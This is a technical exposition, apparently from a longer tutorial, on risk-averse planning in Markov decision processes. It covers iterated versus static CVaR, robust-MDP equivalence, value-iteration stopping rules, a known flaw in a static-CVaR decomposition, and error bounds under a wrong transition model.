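- *No policy does better.* Let π be any policy, even one that remembers the whole history. After a history that ends in state s, taking one more step and then collecting V⋆ is worth at most (TV⋆)(s) = V⋆(s). Working backwards from step N, monotonicity preserves this inequality, so N steps of π followed by a final reward of V⋆ are worth at most V⋆ at the start. The final reward contributes at most γ^N/(1 − γ), which vanishes as N grows.
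- *Some stationary deterministic policy does as well.* In each state, choose an action that attains the maximum in TV⋆. For this policy π, let T^π be the operator T with the maximum over actions replaced by π's choice. Then T^π V⋆ = TV⋆ = V⋆. T^π is also a contraction, and its only fixed point is V^π, so V^π = V⋆.

Randomising does not help either. CVaR is a supremum over c of expressions that are linear in the probabilities, so the CVaR of a mixture of two distributions is at most the average of their CVaRs with the same weights, which is at most the larger of the two.

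Osogami shows that translation invariance, positive homogeneity and a strong form of monotonicity together suffice for dynamic programming with an iterated risk measure of discounted cost, and that iterated CVaR has all three properties. Positive homogeneity lets the discount factor move outside the risk measure, since CVaR(γV) = γ CVaR(V). Bäuerle and Glauner prove the corresponding results for infinite state spaces. They minimise costs and use the name Expected Shortfall for CVaR.

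### Iterated CVaR as a robust MDP

The same fixed point has a second meaning, as an ordinary expected total reward under the worst kernel. Let 𝒫 be the set of all kernels whose row for each (s, a) lies in 𝒬(s, a). For every policy π,

V^π(s) = min over Q in 𝒫 of E^Q[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

For a stationary policy π, V^π is the lowest mean return over the kernels in 𝒫. To prove this, fix a kernel Q in 𝒫 and let T^{π,Q} be the ordinary operator for π under Q. It never gives less than T^π, because T^π takes the minimum over 𝒫. Both operators are monotone, so applying them repeatedly shows that the mean return under Q is at least V^π. For equality, pick the row that minimises Q·V^π for each state and action. Rectangularity ensures that these rows form a kernel in 𝒫. Under this kernel V^π is a fixed point of the ordinary operator, so it is the mean return.

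An adversary who may change the kernel at every visit gains nothing by doing so, because the worst row depends only on V^π and the same row therefore attains the minimum each time. Ho and colleagues cite Ruszczyński (2010), among others, for the connection between robust MDPs and this kind of multi-stage risk problem. Bäuerle and Glauner value this connection because it gives a recursively defined objective an interpretation for the problem as a whole.

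In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) treat the robust problem as a game in which the controller moves and nature responds, knowing the action. They show that both players have optimal deterministic policies, unlike in many classical zero-sum games, and give a counterexample in which swapping the minimum and maximum changes the value. The order makes no difference in the finite model here because each action has a separate set, so nature can choose the worst row for every action in advance.

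The equivalence also shows how severe the repeated CVaR can be. The adversary may multiply a transition's probability by up to 1/τ at each step, and so a path's probability by up to 1/τⁿ over n steps. In the two-state example, the nominal probability that five consecutive attempts all lead to B is 0.00001. At τ = 0.2 the adversary can raise this to about 0.03, whereas a CVaR applied once to the total reward could raise it only to 0.00005.

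### Value iteration and when to stop

To find V⋆ to within ε, a planner can proceed as follows:

1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. Sort the states by V.
3. For each state and action, fill up the worst distribution in that order and compute r(s, a) + γ Q·V. Let W(s) be the largest result in each state.
4. If W and V differ by at most ε(1 − γ) in every state, stop and return the maximising actions from step 3. Otherwise replace V by W and go back to step 2.

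The stopping rule for ordinary MDPs also applies here, because its derivation uses only the contraction. By the triangle inequality, ‖V⋆ − V‖ ≤ ‖TV⋆ − TV‖ + ‖TV − V‖ ≤ γ‖V⋆ − V‖ + ‖TV − V‖, so ‖V⋆ − V‖ ≤ ‖TV − V‖/(1 − γ).

The planner returns a policy π that is greedy for V, meaning that T^π V = TV. Writing V⋆ − V^π as (TV⋆ − TV) + (T^π V − T^π V^π) bounds the policy's loss, ‖V⋆ − V^π‖, by γε + γ(ε + ‖V⋆ − V^π‖). Solving for the loss gives the same bound as in an ordinary MDP, 2γε/(1 − γ), except that the loss here is in iterated CVaR instead of the mean.

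This bound is far too pessimistic when value iteration starts from zero. With rewards in [0, 1], the first round cannot lower any value, and by monotonicity no later round can either. So V ≤ TV = T^π V for the greedy policy π, and applying T^π repeatedly gives TV ≤ V^π. The greedy policy is therefore worth at least as much as the latest guess in every state, and its loss is at most γε. Even if the planner stops early, the current guess never exceeds V⋆.

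Monotonicity and constant shifts give a sharper estimate of V⋆ as well. If the latest round raised every value by at least m and at most M, then

TV + γm/(1 − γ) ≤ V⋆ ≤ TV + γM/(1 − γ).

The lower bound holds because V + m ≤ TV implies TV + γm ≤ T(TV), and so on, and the increments γm, γ²m, … sum to γm/(1 − γ). The upper bound follows in the same way. The gap between the two bounds depends on M − m, so it is small whenever an iteration raises all values by about the same amount, even if that amount is large.

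### The example solved

In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.2, the adversary again raises the probability that risky leads to B from 0.1 to 0.5, but now at every step. For always playing risky, V(B) = 0.9 V(A) as before, and

V(A) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(A) + 0.5 × 0.9 V(A)] = 1 + 0.855 V(A),

which gives V(A) = 1/0.145 ≈ 6.90. Always playing safe is still worth 8. The planner's choice flips from risky, worth 9.17 on average, to safe.

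We can confirm that V⋆ = (8, 7.2) by applying T to it. The safe action is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8, and the risky action is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7.2) = 7.84.

Value iteration from zero runs as follows, where the error is the larger of the errors in A and B:

| Round | Safe | Risky | V(A) | V(B) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 7.20 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 6.30 |
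| 3 | 2.33 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 1.53 | 5.67 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.10 | 5.10 |
| 64 | 7.99 | 7.83 | 7.99 | 7.19 | 0.009 |

Value iteration picks the risky action in round 1 and the safe action in every later round. From round 2 on, the error in both states is exactly 7 × 0.9^(t−1). It first falls below 0.01 in round 64, as does the general bound, 8 × 0.9^t. The stopping rule for ε = 0.01 is met one round later, when the values change by less than 0.001.

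The two-sided bounds are much tighter. Round 3 raises both values by 0.63, so m = M and the bounds coincide. Adding 0.9 × 0.63/0.1 = 5.67 to the values in round 3 gives the exact answer, 8 and 7.2. The bounds rarely coincide in larger problems, but checking them often lets a planner stop much earlier.

As τ falls, the fully risk-averse planner switches from risky to safe at τ ≈ 0.36. If q = 0.1/τ is the altered probability of B, always playing risky is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.09q), which equals the safe policy's value of 8 at q ≈ 0.28. The planner who applied CVaR to a single step and used risk-neutral values for what follows switched earlier, at τ ≈ 0.41. Under the risk-neutral values, a trip to B loses 0.92. At the fully risk-averse planner's switching point, it loses only 0.8, because time spent in A is worth less.

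### Rewards without a bound

The proofs measure distance by the largest gap over all states. If rewards are unbounded across states, that gap can be infinite and the contraction becomes meaningless. The usual fix is a weighted norm, which divides the gap in state s by a positive function b(s) that grows with the rewards. Bäuerle and Glauner call b a bounding function. In their robust model, they require that, under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the expected size of the one-step cost is at most b(s) and the expected value of b at the next state is at most α b(s).

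With such a b, step 1 of the line-by-line proof still works. If |U − V| ≤ d·b, the worst-case means of U and V differ by at most d times the largest Q·b, and hence by at most αd·b(s). T is therefore a contraction with factor αγ if αγ < 1. The shorter proof fails because d·b is no longer a constant that can be pulled out of a monetary risk measure. This explains why Bäuerle and Glauner assume coherence for their main result on infinite horizons. For models that are monotone in the state and have costs bounded below, they replace coherence with additivity for quantities that rise and fall together, which VaR satisfies.

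CVaR alone can make the condition αγ < 1 fail, even when the risk-neutral problem has a finite value. For example, suppose a debt doubles with probability 0.1 in each period and otherwise stays the same, and the cost each period equals its size. The debt grows on average by a factor of 1.1 per period, so at γ = 0.9 the expected total discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times the initial debt. At τ = 0.2 the adversary raises the probability of doubling to 0.5. The average growth factor is then 1.5 for the debt and 1.35 for the discounted cost, so the iterated CVaR is infinite.

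### Average reward instead of discounting

Planners who care about long-run performance often drop the discount factor and maximise the average reward per step. The Bellman equation becomes

g + V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + min over Q in 𝒬(s, a) of Q·V },

where g is the best worst-case average reward and V records how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. Adding a constant to V now adds the same constant to both sides. The operator on the right therefore keeps V and V + c exactly as far apart as they were, in whatever norm, and cannot be a contraction in any.

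The natural response is to ignore constants and measure the distance between two guesses by the span of their difference, which is its largest entry minus its smallest. The span is a semi-norm, meaning that it measures size but can be zero for a non-zero vector. The operator never increases this distance, but it may not reduce it in one step. Suppose there are three states and a single action, where state 1 leads to 2, state 2 leads to 3, and state 3 leads to 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. If two guesses differ by 0, 1 and 0 in the three states, after one step they differ by 1, 0 and 1/2, so the span is still 1. It takes three steps to guarantee that the span shrinks for every pair of guesses that differ by more than a constant, and it then falls by at least half.

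A semi-norm that also looks a few steps ahead turns this into a one-step contraction. Write x for the difference between two guesses and Px for the difference one step later. For the three-state chain, define

N(x) = max { span(x), 2^(1/3) span(Px), 2^(2/3) span(P²x) }.

Replacing x by Px moves each term one place along the list, and the new term past the end, 2 span(P³x), is at most span(x) because three steps halve the span. So N(Px) ≤ 2^(−1/3) N(x), a one-step factor of about 0.79. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) builds a similar semi-norm for ordinary MDPs, and it also starts from the fact that the regularity of the chain appears over several steps, while the analysis of learning algorithms requires a one-step contraction.

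For robust MDPs the result dates from 2025, when *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal) showed that the robust operator for one fixed policy is a contraction in a specially constructed semi-norm. Another version of the paper claims this for the span itself, but the three-state chain is a counterexample. The error in its proof is to infer a one-step contraction from a contraction over several steps.

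Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to the operator with the maximum over actions. Their semi-norm accounts for every deterministic policy and every kernel in the set, and the same contraction factor holds for all of them. They assume that every deterministic policy induces an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain under the nominal kernel, and that, for any sequence of policies, the distributions from different starting states overlap after a fixed number of steps. The ambiguity sets must also be small enough to preserve these properties.

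They treat contamination (in which the adversary controls a fixed share of the probability), TV and Wasserstein sets, but not CVaR. The CVaR sets are convex, as the proof requires, but they can be too large for value iteration to converge. Suppose risky is the only action in the two-state example. At τ = 0.1 the adversary can send the process from A to B every time, so it alternates between the two states. Value iteration from zero, without discounting, gives (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The difference between A and B keeps switching between 1 and 0, although the average reward is 1/2. At τ = 0.2 the adversary can send the process from A to B only half the time, so each round halves the span of the change in values, and value iteration converges.

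Without a discount factor, the simple stopping rule also fails, because it divides the last change by 1 − γ, which is now zero. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, criticise existing tools for stopping anyway, when the result can be arbitrarily far off. Their fast methods with guaranteed accuracy mostly assume that the possible next states are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. CVaR sets violate this assumption, because the adversary can give zero probability to any next state whose nominal probability is at most 1 − τ. But CVaR sets are polytopes, and for these the paper gives a fast method with guaranteed accuracy when the planner maximises undiscounted total reward. For average reward, the planner must either accept convergence without a known error bound or list every corner of every set, and the number of corners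 can grow exponentially with the number of states.

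## Which objective the fixed point optimises

The fixed point of the robust operator is the best iterated CVaR, but a planner who wants protection from bad outcomes may want a different objective. The planner could instead apply CVaR once to the total reward, which gives the static CVaR, or apply it to the expected return across the kernels they think possible, which gives the average return under the worst fraction τ of them.

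Suppose there is no discounting, τ = 0.2, and a planner loses a reward of 1 only if three bad events, each with probability 0.1, happen in a row.

- The expected loss is 0.1³ = 0.001.
- The static CVaR loss is 0.005. The worst fifth of all runs contains every run with a loss, so the average loss there is 0.001/0.2.
- The iterated CVaR loss is 0.125. The adversary raises the probability of each event from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.5³ = 0.125.
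- The loss across kernels depends on what the planner believes. If 0.1 is certainly right, there is only one kernel and the loss is 0.001. If the planner thinks the probability is 0.05 with chance 0.8 and 0.3 with chance 0.2, the worst fifth of the kernels has an expected loss of 0.3³ = 0.027.

The iterated loss is 25 times the static one.

### Static CVaR as a budget for the whole run

Applied to whole runs, the density-ratio formula lets an adversary multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/τ. Any distribution over runs splits, by the chain rule, into a product of transition probabilities. Let δ_t be the altered probability of the transition at step t divided by its nominal probability. The static CVaR is then the lowest expected total reward that an adversary can cause while

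δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/τ on every run of T steps.

Chow and colleagues stated this result and presented it as a reason to use static CVaR against modelling errors. Iterated CVaR allows a factor of up to 1/τ at each step, whereas static CVaR limits the product of the factors over all steps to 1/τ. In the example, the adversary can apply the whole factor of 5 to the first event and leave the other two unchanged, or raise each event's probability from 0.1 to about 0.171. Either way, the probability that all three events occur is 0.005.

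Chow and colleagues write each δ_t as a function of only the current and next state, but the equality requires the altered probabilities to depend on the whole history, as Grand-Clément allows. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses each cost 1 for tails, and the state between them does not record the first result. At τ = 0.75, CVaR is the average cost of the worst three of the four equally likely runs, which cost 2, 1 and 1, so it equals 4/3. An adversary who cannot remember the first toss can raise the expected cost only to 7/6. The constraint also links transitions out of different states, so the set of kernels is not rectangular and the operator on states alone cannot compute the worst case.

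Whether CVaR is applied at every step or to the total reward can reverse a decision. In the two-state example at τ = 0.2, always playing safe is worth exactly 8, which is more than the iterated CVaR of always playing risky (6.90) but less than its static CVaR (at least 8.08). The static bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A density ratio between 0 and 1/τ with mean 1 has variance at most 1/τ − 1, so CVaR is at least the mean minus √(1/τ − 1) standard deviations. The total reward from always playing risky has a mean of 9.17 and a standard deviation of about 0.55, which gives the bound of 8.08. The static value is higher than the iterated one because the trips to B partly average out over a long run, and taking a tail average at every step removes that benefit.

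### An operator on states and risk levels

To optimise static CVaR step by step, the planner has to remember how much of the budget is left. Chow and colleagues, building on a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, add the current risk level y to the state. With rewards instead of costs, their operator is

(TV)(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) },

where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the ξ(s′) average 1 under P. The new level yξ(s′) is the share of the runs through s′ that belong to the tail. If ξ(s′) = 1/y, the level rises to 1, all runs through s′ are in the tail, and the planner takes plain averages from there on. In the example of the three events, raising the first from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the level from 0.2 to 1. The expected loss after that is 0.1² = 0.01, and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

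Like the operator on states alone, this one is a γ-contraction because the set of allowed ξ depends on y and P but not on V, so it has exactly one bounded fixed point. Because y is continuous, Chow and colleagues store values on a grid of y levels and interpolate yV(s, y) linearly between them.

They also claimed that the fixed point is the best static CVaR from every state and at every level, and that acting greedily on it yields an optimal policy. These results would have solved the problem for all levels at once.

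### A unique fixed point with the wrong value

The claim is false, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Their counterexample needs a single decision and τ = 0.5. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/2 each. In s₂ the planner simply receives 10. In s₁ the planner can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it and receive −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. (Rescaling would bring these rewards into [0, 1].)

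The best static CVaR is 0:

- If the planner gambles, the worst half of the outcomes consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3. Its average is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14.
- If the planner declines, the worst half consists of all the runs through s₁, which pay 0.
- Randomising between the two does not help, just as it does not for iterated CVaR.

To apply the operator, let q be the altered probability of s₁, which can take any value from 0 to 1 because 0.5/τ = 1. The level on arriving in s₁ is then 0.5 × q/0.5 = q. For q above 0.4, the CVaR of the gamble at that level is 100 − 60/q, which is positive when q exceeds 0.6. The operator's maximising action in s₁ is therefore to take the gamble at levels above 0.6 and decline it at lower ones. The table gives the resulting value at the start.

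| Altered probability q of s₁ | Always gamble | Always decline | Better action for this q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all q | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The operator returns 4, but no policy achieves more than 0. The planner must commit to an action in s₁ before the worst half of the outcomes is determined. The operator instead lets the planner see the level, and hence q, before choosing, so the planner gambles exactly when the adversary has made s₁ so likely that the gamble's good outcomes count too. Swapping the maximum and the minimum in this way cannot lower the result, so the fixed point is never below the true optimum, and any error makes the planner overconfident.

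For a fixed policy that ignores the level, there is no maximum to swap with the minimum. The minima in the table for always gambling and always declining, −14 and 0, are the true static CVaRs. Hau and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, which concerns evaluation only, is correct. Hau and colleagues suspect that others missed the failure in optimisation because the decomposition works for evaluation. Several later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles had adopted the flawed version. A finer grid of levels does not remove the error, which is in the equation.

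Whether such a decomposition works depends on the risk measure. Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition for VaR works for optimisation, because its formula maximises over levels and the order of two maximisations can be swapped. A decomposition that Ni and Lai proposed for EVaR fails even with a single action. Iterated CVaR avoids the problem because its level is τ at every step, whatever the adversary did earlier.

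Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when the decomposition goes wrong. They consider a policy that chooses actions by state and level, and show that its value under the operator is never below its true static CVaR. The two are equal exactly when the worst reweighting of whole runs can be translated into levels along each run that meet three requirements together:

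1. The level at the end of a run equals τ times the run's total density ratio.
2. The density ratios at each step average 1.
3. At every level along the run, the policy would choose the action that the run actually contains.

The counterexample violates the last requirement. The operator's policy declines at level 0.6 or below and gambles above it. The adversary's best choice is q = 0.6, so a planner who reaches s₁ declines and receives 0. The two actions tie at that level, and breaking the tie the other way would give the planner a static CVaR of −14. When the planner declines, the worst half of the outcomes consists of the runs through s₁, so the level in s₁ should be 1, but at that level the policy gambles. No assignment of levels meets the requirement, and the operator assigns a value of 4 to a policy whose static CVaR is 0.

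Godbout and Durand then show that no single policy on pairs of state and level can be optimal for every starting level, whatever algorithm computes it. Their proof uses a version of the example with three actions. The best policies for τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach s₁ at level 0.5, and each needs a different action there. In this version, the operator's policy at τ = 0.5 also takes a strictly suboptimal action. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

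### Tracking the reward collected so far

A different addition to the state does give the right answer. It starts from the formula for CVaR as a maximum over a cutoff c. With Z for the total reward,

max over π of CVaR_τ(Z) = max over c of { c − (1/τ) × min over π of E[(c − Z)₊] }.

Both outer operations are maximisations, so their order does not matter. For each c, the planner then minimises the expected shortfall of the total below c, which requires tracking the reward collected so far. Bäuerle and Ott proposed this state variable in 2011.

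Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a simple way to turn the inner problem into an ordinary MDP. Let f(z) = c − (c − z)₊/τ, and let x be the reward collected so far. In the enlarged state (s, x), action a pays

f(x + r(s, a)) − f(x),

and x becomes x + r(s, a). The payments along a run cancel in pairs and leave f(Z) − f(0). Maximising their expected sum is therefore the same as maximising E[f(Z)], which is what the formula requires for that c. In effect, each unit of reward counts 1/τ times until the total reaches c and counts for nothing after that. Chávez and Li prove this for a finite number of steps without discounting, and use it to bound the number of samples that a planner needs. Some optimal policy never randomises and depends on the past only through x.

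With discounting it is easier to track the amount still missing from the target. After a reward r, a run that began with target c needs a further total of (c − r)/γ from the next state, measured in that state's own units. The lowest expected shortfall W(s, c) therefore satisfies

W(s, c) = min over a of γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, (c − r(s, a))/γ).

The right-hand side shrinks the gap between any two guesses by a factor of γ, but the solution is unique only among functions that stay within a bounded distance of c₊. The zero function also solves the equation, so value iteration that starts from zero stays there. Starting from c₊ instead leads to the true shortfall.

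In this form, W does not depend on τ, so one table of W serves every risk level and starting state, and the planner only has to choose the c that maximises c − W(s, c)/τ. This avoids a drawback that Godbout and Durand attribute to tracking rewards, which is that the planner has to solve the problem again for each risk level. In the counterexample, the lowest expected shortfall at the start is c/2 for any c between 0 and 10, and declining attains it. At τ = 0.5, these cutoffs give c − c = 0 and all others give less, so the method finds the true optimum.

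The drawback is that the state includes a continuous variable, c, which a planner normally has to put on a grid. W changes by at most as much as c does, so a fine grid introduces only a small error, but the table can be far larger than the S numbers that iterated CVaR requires.

### CVaR across uncertain kernels

Iterated and static CVaR both take the kernel as given. A planner who is unsure of the kernel can instead put a probability distribution ν over kernels. A policy's expected return then varies with the kernel drawn from ν, and the planner can maximise the CVaR of that expected return. This objective averages over the randomness within a run, so only uncertainty about the kernel counts as risk.

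*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* studies which risk measures ρ allow dynamic programming for this kind of objective. It defines the natural operator, which applies ρ to the one-step look-ahead under a random kernel. This operator is a γ-contraction for any monotone and translation-invariant ρ, including CVaR, but that again leaves open whether its fixed point is the objective the planner intended.

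With CVaR, the fixed point can differ from the CVaR of the expected return. Suppose a state leads to X or Y with known probability 1/2 each. The kernel's rows for X and Y are uncertain, and the planner believes that the expected returns from X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the expected return from the first state is the average of the two. Its CVaR at τ = 0.2 is about 0.21, because the two are unlikely to be very low together. The operator instead takes the CVaR at X and Y separately, which gives 0.1 for each, and averages them to get 0.1.

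The paper's theorem covers every risk measure that is law-invariant (its value depends only on the distribution of the return), monotone and not constant. It requires the value functions to satisfy their Bellman equation in every MDP where the rows for different states are independent and the possible kernels form a convex set. Two cases arise:

- *Static kernels.* Nature draws one kernel at the start and keeps it. Only the worst case and the best case satisfy the requirement.
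- *Resampled kernels.* Nature draws a new kernel at every step. The mean satisfies it as well.

The worst case, the best case and the mean are the objectives of robust, optimistic and risk-neutral planning, respectively. The same risk measures qualify whether the equation has to hold for fixed stationary policies or for the optimal value. Replacing monotonicity with a form of continuity also excludes the worst and best cases, which leaves only the mean for resampled kernels and no risk measure for static ones. Requiring the equation to hold only for convex sets and independent rows makes the negative result stronger, because the excluded risk measures fail even in these favourable models.

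The proof first shows that dynamic programming requires ρ to be positively homogeneous and to add up over independent variables. CVaR does not add up over independent variables, as the example with X and Y shows, and the entropic risk measure is not positively homogeneous. Monotone measures that add up over independent variables are mixtures of entropic risk measures, and homogeneity leaves only the worst case, the mean, the best case and mixtures of these three. The probabilities of two successive uncertain transitions multiply, which rules out the mixtures.

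For static kernels, the expected return is generally not a fixed point of the operator, because the same unknown row applies on every visit. In the paper's example, a state gives a reward of 1, and the process then stays there with an unknown probability, uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise ends. At γ = 1/2 the expected return is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. Applying the operator once to this value gives 1.35, because the operator treats the next visit as a fresh draw of the probability.

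The theorem shows that no Bellman equation on the original states solves the planner's problem for these objectives, though the problem may still be solvable in other ways. The paper's suggested alternatives are to add variables to the state, optimise the objective directly by gradient methods, or give up law-invariance and nest the risk measure. Iterated CVaR does the last of these, which is why it can keep a simple Bellman equation. Percentile and Bayesian methods are other approaches to the problem.

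### Is iterated CVaR too cautious?

Chow and colleagues call iterated risk very conservative, because it allows the worst case at every step, and consider their shared budget much less conservative. The example that opened this section supports them, and would do so more strongly with τ = 0.1. The iterated loss would then be 1, as if the three bad events were certain, while the static loss would be 0.01.

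But the comparison can go the other way, for example when any one of the same three events is enough to cause the loss.

| Where CVaR at τ = 0.2 is applied | Loss if it takes all three events | Loss if it takes any one |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (expected loss) | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Total reward (static) | 0.005 | 1 |
| Every step (iterated) | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Uncertain kernels (0.05 or 0.3) | 0.027 | 0.657 |

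A loss now occurs in 27.1% of runs, so the worst fifth consists entirely of losses and the static figure is 1. The iterated adversary can raise the probability of each event only to 0.5, which leaves a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance of avoiding all three. The figures differ because the static level y rises after a bad event, making the planner less cautious about the next one, and falls after a good event, making it more cautious, while the iterated level stays at τ. Iterated CVaR therefore gives more weight than static CVaR to losses that require several bad events in a row, and can give less weight to dangers that recur until one of them strikes.

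The gamble in s₁ shows that the choice of objective can change the decision. At τ = 0.7, the static CVaR at the start is 2.86 for declining and −7.14 for gambling, so a static planner declines. An iterated planner values the gamble at 14.3 on reaching s₁ and the policy that accepts it at 11.2 at the start, so it gambles.

The main advantage of iterated CVaR is consistency over time, as the same numbers show. Before the start, the static planner intends to decline at τ = 0.7. If it reaches s₁ and applies the same criterion to what remains, the gamble is worth 14.3, against 0 for declining, so it changes its plan. The planner can prevent this reversal by keeping its original target, but then it has to follow a rule that looks wrong from the current state. An iterated planner that replans in any state reaches the same decision as before. Each round also takes little more computation than ordinary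 value iteration, and some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic.

The charge of over-caution has a stronger answer when the planner fears a wrong kernel, because modelling errors tend to recur. Suppose the bad events in the original example really have probability 0.2 each, twice the estimate. The true expected loss is then 0.2³ = 0.008. The static CVaR loss of 0.005 is too low, because doubling three probabilities multiplies the probability of the run by 8 and the static budget allows a factor of only 5. The iterated figure of 0.125 is well above the true loss, and would equal it if every probability were really 0.5. Chow and colleagues' case for static CVaR as protection against modelling errors is therefore weak for long runs, where small errors multiply at every step. Static CVaR is better suited to a planner who trusts the kernel and cares about the total from a single run.

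The more serious objection to iterated CVaR is that its value depends on when the planner learns the outcomes. If a single step decided all three events at once, with probability 0.001 of a loss, the distribution of the total would be the same, but the iterated loss would fall from 0.125 to 0.005. Grand-Clément identifies this failure of law-invariance as one of the main problems with nested risk measures. τ therefore has meaning only relative to the length of a time step, and a planner who models the same problem in days instead of weeks may choose a different policy. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic risk measure is both consistent over time and law-invariant. Among coherent measures, only the mean and the worst case have both properties.

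Choosing a milder τ for the iterated objective does not remove the difference. To match the static loss of 0.005 when all three events are needed, the planner would have to raise τ from 0.2 to about 0.58. At that level, the iterated loss when any one event is enough is only 0.43, while the static loss at τ = 0.2 is 1. A planner who wants the static objective therefore has to optimise it directly. In the iterated objective, τ has to be chosen for its effect at each step, where it limits how far any single transition probability may be wrong.

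## How far the fixed point moves when the transition model is wrong

Value iteration returns the fixed point for whatever transition kernel the planner supplies. Let P be the real kernel, T its robust CVaR operator and V the fixed point of T. A planner who supplies a different kernel P̂ applies a different operator T̂ and gets its fixed point V̂. The distance between V̂ and V depends on how P̂ differs from P, regardless of whether P̂ came from data, a simulator or a guess.

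### From one step to the whole horizon

Split the error into two parts:

V̂ − V = (T̂V̂ − T̂V) + (T̂V − TV).

T̂ is a contraction, so the first bracket is at most γ‖V̂ − V‖. Moving that term to the left gives

‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ ‖T̂V − TV‖ / (1 − γ).

We can therefore bound the whole error by applying the wrong operator T̂ once to the correct values V and measuring how far they move. This is the same argument as the stopping rule of value iteration, with V as a guess at the fixed point of T̂. One round changes that guess by T̂V − TV, because TV = V. Exchanging the two kernels gives the same inequality with V̂ in place of V on the right.

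T̂ and T differ only in the CVaR of the next value. In the formula CVaR_τ(V) = sup over c of { c − E[(c − V)₊]/τ }, the best cutoff c always lies between the lowest and highest values of V. Two suprema differ by at most the largest difference between their expressions at the same c, so

|CVaR under P̂ − CVaR under P| ≤ (1/τ) × max over c of |E_P̂[(c − V)₊] − E_P[(c − V)₊]|.

For these cutoffs, (c − V)₊ lies between 0 and span(V). Changing P to P̂ moves TV(P̂, P) of the probability mass, and each unit moved changes the expectation by at most span(V), so the one-step error is at most TV(P̂, P) × span(V)/τ. Deng and colleagues use the same step, but their printed inequality is missing the factor that contains V. Without that factor, the right-hand side is always zero because P̂ and P both sum to 1.

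Combining the two results gives

‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ γ × TV × span(V) / (τ(1 − γ)),

where TV is now the largest distance between the rows of P̂ and P over all states and actions. Each factor has its own source:

- γ appears because the error affects only the next state's value, which is one step away.
- TV is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.
- span(V) is the most that a misplaced unit of probability can cost.
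- 1/τ appears because a share d of all outcomes can make up a share d/τ of the tail.
- 1/(1 − γ) adds up the same error over every future step.

With rewards in [0, 1], span(V) can be as large as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so in the worst case the error grows with the square of that horizon. The one-step error cannot exceed span(V), so TV/τ can be capped at 1.

### The example with a wrong probability

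Consider always playing risky in the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.2, and suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.1. The adversary then raises it to 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 instead of 0.5. Since V(A) = 1/(0.1 + 0.09q), where q is the altered probability, the value of A comes out at 7.35 instead of 6.90. The span of V is V(A) − V(B) = 0.69, so the bound on the error is

0.9 × 0.02 × 0.69 / (0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.62,

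against an actual error of 0.46.

The bound is loose here only because it multiplies the one-step error by 1/(1 − γ) = 10, as if the planner made that error at every step, when the model is wrong only in A. The one-step error itself is 0.02 × 0.69/0.2 = 0.069, as large as the bound allows. Under the model's worst case, the discounted number of visits to A is 7.35, which equals V̂(A) because each visit to A earns 1 and each visit to B earns 0. The overstatement in A is therefore 7.35 × 0.9 × 0.069 = 0.46. Deng and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed policy, the overstatement in any state is at most the sum of the one-step errors, discounted and weighted by how often the worst-case process visits each state.

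A risk-neutral planner with the same wrong model gets 9.33 instead of 9.17, an error of 0.15. CVaR triples the error, less than the factor of 1/τ = 5. The CVaR adversary sends the process to B more often, so the process visits A less, and the gap in value between A and B shrinks from 0.92 to 0.69.

The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The last column gives the action chosen by a planner who uses iterated CVaR and knows that safe is worth 8.

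| Model's probability of B | Estimated value of risky | Error | Bound on the error | Error for the mean | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6.49 | −0.40 | 0.62 | −0.15 | safe |
| 0.10 (correct) | 6.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | safe |
| 0.08 | 7.35 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.15 | safe |
| 0.05 | 8.16 | 1.27 | 1.55 | 0.40 | risky |
| 0.02 | 9.17 | 2.28 | 2.48 | 0.65 | risky |
| 0 | 10.00 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.83 | risky |

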